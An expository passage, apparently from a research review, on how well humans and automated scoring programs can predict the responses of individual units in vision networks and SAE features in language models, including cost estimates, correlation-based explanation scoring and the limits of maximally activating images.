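Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly to help others replace the participants with a program.

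According to Colin and colleagues, some of the same researchers later built such a program, which produces answers by measuring how similar pairs of images look. Its scores correlate with human results. Most of the differences it measures between networks come from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret, which the researchers link to superposition.

The program is a decoder with a fixed rule, so it can treat every unit the same way. The test still includes human knowledge, though, because a measure of perceptual similarity imitates human judgment. The pixel-by-pixel formula suggested earlier for robust networks would avoid this.

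*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar process for language models. One model reads passages on which a unit is active and writes a description of what the unit responds to. A second step tests how well the description predicts activations. OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 as the judge, and the research group EleutherAI later made it about 150 times cheaper.

In the version that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses, a model rates how well each token of a document fits the description, for instance from 0 to 9. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the unit's actual activations. The score covers every token, including those with moderate activations, so it avoids the main weakness of choosing between two extremes. But the descriptions summarize activations on ordinary text. To test extrapolation from x*, the model writing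 the description would have to see only that input.

### Success without a guarantee

An accuracy of 82% is consistent with the theorem that no decoder can guarantee even the coarse prediction. Geirhos and colleagues explain that people can be right about a particular unit f, but the same predictions would be wrong for another possible unit f′ with the same extreme images.

For example, x* might show feathers for both units, while f responds to photographs of feathers and f′ to photographs of doughnuts. A participant who always picks the feathers over the doughnut would then always be right about f and always wrong about f′.

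The experiments also show that trained networks contain units like f more often than units like f′. If the two were equally common, people would average 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues chose their units at random, so their averages also estimate how often people guess correctly about the units of a given network. This is evidence about the typical case, which the theorems don't settle, but only for the kind of photographs tested.

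Average scores don't show whether people can predict a particular unit's responses. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to find this out in advance. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units active in one small area of an image, or on few images, were not reliably easier to predict. Success on the easy task also did not guarantee success on the harder one. The straightness of the search path near a photograph is related to human scores, but too weakly to establish that a particular unit is predictable.

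A user's confidence is also an unreliable guide to how well they can predict a unit's responses. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, the network on which they were worst at locating the activation. A user can still test a guess by measuring the unit's activation on varied photographs, but then the evidence comes from the photographs instead of the maximizing input x*.
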